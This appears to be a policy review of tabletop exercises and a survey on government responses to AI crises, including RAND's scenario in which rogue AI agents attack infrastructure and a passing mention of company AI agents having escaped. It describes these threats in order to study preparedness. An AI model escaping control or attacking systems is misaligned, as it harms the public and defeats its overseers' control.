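| Suspect | Preferred response | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| Rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Necessary partner |

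The players recognised that they could not combine these responses. The United States could hardly mobilise against China near Taiwan while asking Beijing for close cooperation on network security. A wrong first guess could therefore waste time and might also destroy the cooperation needed for the right response.

Once the players knew about the rogue agents, all four groups considered international cooperation vital, including with China. They thought a back channel to Beijing, set up beforehand, would help. The planned US-China channel for AI incidents would be similar. But every player had an American role, so the exercise provides no evidence about whether Beijing would respond.

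The players also looked for steps they would not regret, whoever had caused the crisis. They wanted to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and plan how to disable dangerous machines. This supports the emergency planners who say that much of the work doesn't depend on who the culprit is. Officials might still regret some of these steps, since isolating a data centre by mistake could cut a hospital off from its records.

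These steps would have been hard to carry out. Players wanted to shut down the riskiest machines and leave the rest running, but they did not know which were most vulnerable or whether the government could organise a shutdown. Private companies own the machines, and some of the manufacturers are abroad. Players fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general categories of critical infrastructure for a list of what to protect. They also wanted someone who could quickly examine an AI model, trace its owner and work out whether the attack was an accident. Many pointed out that the people with those skills mostly work for AI companies.

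One group realised that the attackers might have compromised the telephones and networks it needed to respond. Two groups argued about the public's role. Some players thought citizens might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

Players said the United States had neither a detailed response plan nor the means to carry one out. Some may not have known about existing plans, but a plan that former cabinet-level officials and their staff have never heard of is unlikely to guide the first hours of a crisis.

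Current or former government officials filled 17 of the about 50 places in the four groups, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled 33. Only the last group consisted entirely of officials. RAND is considering further runs in which players can attribute the attack quickly. These could show whether faster attribution changes decisions or players only believe that it would.

### When a state is the adversary

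The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran three games in which a hostile state attacked the United States. Players again took cabinet-level roles. CSIS varied the damage, the adversary and the certainty about who was responsible (Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri, 2025, *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*).

| Game | Deaths | Confidence in attribution | Reaction |
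|---|---|---|---|
| Russia attacks the power grid in winter | A few, indirectly | Very low | Players disagree about whether to accuse Moscow yet |
| China attacks a Chicago water plant during a crisis over Taiwan | More, among thousands of people poisoned | Low | Players concentrate on Taiwan and discuss retaliating in kind |
| Iran destroys the Hoover Dam | Thousands | High | Players call at once for military strikes |

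Players responded more slowly and tentatively when they were less certain that a government was behind the attack. In the Russian game, one security company blamed the Russian government, another blamed activist hackers, and the National Security Agency had not reached a conclusion. One participant wanted to punish somebody but admitted "we are not sure who to impose costs against". Another thought the government should be willing to "jump the gun" and name Russia publicly.

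Harding and colleagues treat this hesitation mainly as a weakness that attackers exploit. That makes sense if the attacker is a state, but hesitation looks more like a safeguard if the attacker might not be a state. If the second security company had been right, the players who wanted to act early would have punished a nuclear power for something activists did. However, the designers had made Russia the attacker, so no player experienced the consequences of blaming the wrong party.

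The players had reasons to delay besides caution. Those with cyber expertise explained that the United States had few cyberweapons ready to use against Russian infrastructure, and that preparing an attack would probably take weeks. Others wondered how they could justify force to allies without firm evidence. A government that badly wanted to retaliate might therefore have to wait, which would give investigators time, although conventional weapons would be ready much sooner.

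The Iranian game does not show that firm attribution makes officials more violent, because two other things changed at the same time. Thousands of people had died in that game, and Iran is weaker than Russia or China. Harding and colleagues acknowledge the problem and want to run more games that vary one factor at a time.

In RAND's exercises, by contrast, players who did not know whether more attacks were coming favoured more aggressive responses and preventive measures, even disruptive ones. The two results are compatible, because doubt about who attacked discourages retaliation, while doubt about whether more attacks are coming encourages protective action. A president in a real crisis would probably feel both pressures. Some preparations, such as putting forces on alert, can look protective at home but threatening abroad.

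The two sets of players also differed on whether the attacker's intent mattered. Most of the CSIS players thought it did not, and one cared only about changing Iran's calculation of risk. RAND's players wanted to know whether the attack was deliberate. One likely reason is that RAND's suspects included AI agents, while the CSIS players assumed that a person had ordered the attack. If a company's agents had escaped, as OpenAI's did before the break-in at Hugging Face, a government that ignored intent might punish an accident as an act of war.

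RAND's Two Moonshots scenario leaves out the question of responsibility. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs in which American intelligence reports that China's leaders will spend $200 billion to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. AGI roughly means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. An American company then announces that it has reached AGI first and asks for the government's support.

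Players who most feared falling behind wanted to slow China's progress or speed up America's, while those more worried about safety were willing to give up some advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. The players spent much of their time debating whether the technical claims were true and how long any lead would last. But they were all arguing about policy towards China, whereas in Robot Insurgency, players who agreed about China policy could still have recommended opposite actions because they suspected different attackers.

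### Two imaginary epidemics

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a scenario that RAND ran ten times with 119 participants, including senior officials and subject experts. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus generated with AI, causing a pandemic, while several states and non-state actors race to acquire similar weapons.

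Players' recommendations depended on how they answered four questions:

- Does AI merely add to existing biological dangers, or change them fundamentally?
- Should governments restrict AI models, or concentrate on the people most likely to misuse them?
- At what point should a government threaten or use force?
- How much scientific and commercial progress should it give up for security?

They most wanted better biological surveillance and early warning. They also wanted to monitor the spread of AI-enabled weapons and to strengthen intelligence and counterintelligence.

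People who disagree about other choices can easily support early warning, because it helps regardless of what caused the illness and whether the government later restricts models or pursues suspects.

The proposed playbooks would be harder to write, because they are meant to address the four disputed questions with these capabilities. A plan that relied on restricting models would give the main role to regulators and AI companies, while one that relied on finding particular groups would give it to intelligence agencies and the police. Officials would have to choose between the two approaches, or at least decide which came first, before they could name a leader. A threat of retaliation might deter a state from copying the virus, but it would be useless against the laboratory whose mistake started the pandemic.

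An exercise by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, and the Munich Security Conference involved a more relevant attacker, an extremist group that causes a pandemic with the help of AI. In the scenario, the group poses as a biotechnology company to obtain what it needs, and more than 60 million people die. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) reports that 14 senior figures met for the exercise in February 2025. They included the deputy director of a security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing and the founder of Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation.

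They judged the scenario plausible and agreed that existing security regimes were not equipped for such threats. They also agreed that governments needed an official international forum to assess these threats, but had little enthusiasm for a new formal regime. They imagined a forum that would analyse dangers, forecast the worst scenarios and discuss red lines, functions that do not include directing a response.

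The scenario largely avoids the question of who should lead. By the second of its three stages, four weeks after the first, investigators have identified the extremists, and fewer than 10,000 people have died. In the last stage, a year later, the players act as an international commission and recommend ways to prevent another attack. The exercise is therefore better evidence about prevention than about leadership. It would have tested the players much harder if the culprits had stayed unknown for longer and some of the evidence had pointed to a government.

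Severance and colleagues recommend building support for the AIxBio Global Forum, but NTI itself set up the forum, so their recommendation is not independent evidence that it is a good idea. They also note that their recommendations do not necessarily reflect the participants' views. An exercise alongside the same conference a year earlier had also featured a pathogen designed with AI. According to FP Analytics (2024), it involved 24 senior leaders and showed an urgent need for coordination between sectors. The two exercises may have reached similar conclusions because the need is real, or because conferences of this kind attract people who already believe in coordination.

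### Criminals, ministers and a national champion

European officials struggled to manage a simulated crisis even though everyone knew that criminals were responsible. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members in each.

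In the first turn, criminals are carrying out large-scale cyberattacks with FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model that the players' government has publicly backed and funded. In the second, another developer releases an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards.

The officials first had to decide whether they were in a crisis. A steady rise in cyberattacks, unlike an explosion, has no obvious starting point, and no one had agreed in advance how bad things had to get before ministers took over from technical agencies. Participants spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. National agencies also lacked a basic assessment of how exposed critical systems were, so they could not decide which to protect first.

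The ministers' relationship with the developer made the crisis harder to manage. To act against FlowGPT, they had to admit that they had backed a dangerous product and damage a company they considered a strategic asset. They also had no reliable way to test the model themselves, so they depended on what the company chose to tell them. Participants suggested using public funding and contracts as leverage to obtain more information, which might work well with a national champion but hardly at all with a foreign developer.

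The open-weight model then removed most of that leverage, so officials could no longer manage the danger mainly through one company. They considered protecting critical systems more directly, including by simulating attacks on them. In public communication, they found specific advice to the most exposed organisations more useful than general warnings or silence.

Participants had to decide whether to share intelligence only with trusted allies or more widely, even with possible adversaries. They wanted international arrangements that governments could activate quickly, because negotiations during the crisis were too slow.

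These three sessions are the closest match to a criminal attack with a commercial model, and they suggest that attribution is not the only problem. The officials did not have to rule out a suspected government, but they still lacked a threshold for action, independent advice and a way to deal with the second model. However, all three groups played the same scenario, and one without a national champion might have led to quite different arguments.

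*Tabletop exercise on cyber crisis with Malaysia's security sector* (2026), published by the think tank ISIS Malaysia, describes a simulated four-week campaign of cyberattacks and disinformation. Players from security agencies, regulators and businesses responded well within their own areas but seldom worked together, even though there was a recognised body to take charge and the facilitators had told them they could cooperate.

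Players could take problems to Malaysia's National Security Council, but this was not enough because agencies lacked shared systems and joint procedures and tended to act in parallel. The organisers concluded that the Council might have to drive cooperation itself during a crisis. They noted that attacks can spread within hours, while government coordination usually takes days or weeks. Players were also unsure what should follow an investigation, including whether the Attorney General's office had to check the findings before anyone named a culprit.

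The organisers acknowledge a simpler possible explanation, that players kept to their own responsibilities because they thought their roles required it. Time was also short, and the format did not let players adapt to events as they would in reality. Despite these flaws, the exercise is a useful warning for countries that plan to solve the problem by naming a lead authority, because officials who have never worked together may wait for that authority to tell them what to do.

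### Whom the experts trust

For *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, an applied research project at the Geneva Graduate Institute, Ebner, Jamal and colleagues surveyed 17 people and interviewed experts about how countries could cooperate before an AI crisis. The survey respondents included diplomats, policymakers, technical experts, academics, and staff of companies, international organisations and civil society groups. Most respondents had advisory roles.

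The respondents rated the main actors in AI governance from 1 to 5 on trustworthiness, willingness to share safety information, alignment with the public interest, interest in collaboration, and initiative. Academics and researchers came first, averaging 3.67, and private companies came last, averaging 2.54. Respondents still saw companies as having essential technical knowledge and control over how models develop. The ratings did not cover the ability to stop an attack, on which companies might have ranked first and academics near the bottom.

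The survey had 17 respondents, so each one accounts for almost six percentage points of any result. Few of them came from companies, which may have lowered the companies' score. Ebner and colleagues think the finding still holds, partly because academics were just as scarce in the sample and rated their own group below the average it received from all respondents. This supports the finding a little, but it doesn't show how a larger and more balanced group would have answered.

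The respondents considered capacity building, incident reporting and shared categories of risk the most feasible areas for near-term cooperation. They thought countries were least likely to share computing power or details of advanced models. This is fairly encouraging for crisis management, since governments can agree on what counts as an incident, and whom to tell, without giving away commercial or military secrets. But investigators might need those model details to find out how an attack happened.

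When asked what makes coordination work, respondents put political support first, ahead of legitimacy and legal authority. Most of those who described barriers to cooperation mentioned conflicting interests, especially between companies and governments. A forum with a strong mandate could therefore still fail if leaders did not want to use it.

A separate set of answers about Latin America shows that some regions are far from choosing a leader. Nearly four in five respondents saw the lack of a regional framework as a constraint. They split almost evenly over whether a common approach should be anchored by the UN's economic commission for the region or the trade bloc Mercosur, neither of which is an emergency service. The percentages suggest that only about nine people answered these questions. One interviewee worried particularly about armed groups in the region using AI, and another doubted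 that its countries would coordinate their rules.

### What a few hours in a room cannot show

The exercises and the survey agree most clearly about companies. RAND's American players needed experts from AI laboratories, the European officials could not check what a developer told them, and the Geneva respondents trusted companies least. Governments would thus depend on companies they don't fully trust, when they have the least time to check what those companies tell them. The exercises and the survey also support agreeing in advance on basic matters, such as what counts as an incident and how quickly to report it.

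Part of this agreement comes from how organisers choose participants. RAND invited officials who had worked on AI or shown an interest in it, as well as others whose agencies an AI crisis would affect. People who already take a danger seriously are likely to ask for more preparation after spending two hours in a frightening scenario about it. A finance minister who had to pay for the backup systems might have been less supportive.

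Participants disagree more about which danger matters most. The experts in Munich found an AI-enabled pandemic plausible and wanted action soon. Considering both severity and probability over five years, the Geneva respondents ranked military uses of AI first among seven risks, disruption of critical infrastructure second and biological threats last. Biosecurity specialists were prominent in Munich and diplomats in Geneva, so the difference may reflect the participants' professions as much as the evidence.

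Fifty players in four rooms are also closer to four observations than to fifty, because a confident former official can persuade everyone else at the table. Most of the exercises took place in Western countries. Malaysia's was an exception, although the American embassy supported it. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* describes a full-day exercise with Canadian officials, academics and business people, but countries with weak hospitals and few AI specialists hardly appear in any of this work.

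RAND's exercises did not include a foreign government that could refuse a call, lie or misunderstand a message. Some participants did play China in a simulation in Washington in April 2025. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) reports general impressions of that event, including one attendee's complaint that there was "no plan, no manual", but no measured results. Attendees at a Washington symposium are also a doubtful guide to how Beijing would behave.

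It is unclear whether such exercises understate or overstate how well governments would cope. Real officials have large staffs, secret intelligence and colleagues who know the existing plans, so a two-hour exercise may make them look more helpless than they are. But players are also rested, can skip a week of the crisis, and don't have to face the consequences of their mistakes, a grieving public or rivals who want their jobs.

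A more revealing exercise would put American officials, Chinese officials and engineers from an AI company in separate rooms, linked only by channels that exist in reality. The organisers could choose the culprit at random, so that the same evidence was sometimes left by a guilty state and sometimes forged by a gang. After enough runs, they could count how often players accused an innocent government and whether calls between the rooms made this less likely. None of the published exercises seems to have measured this.
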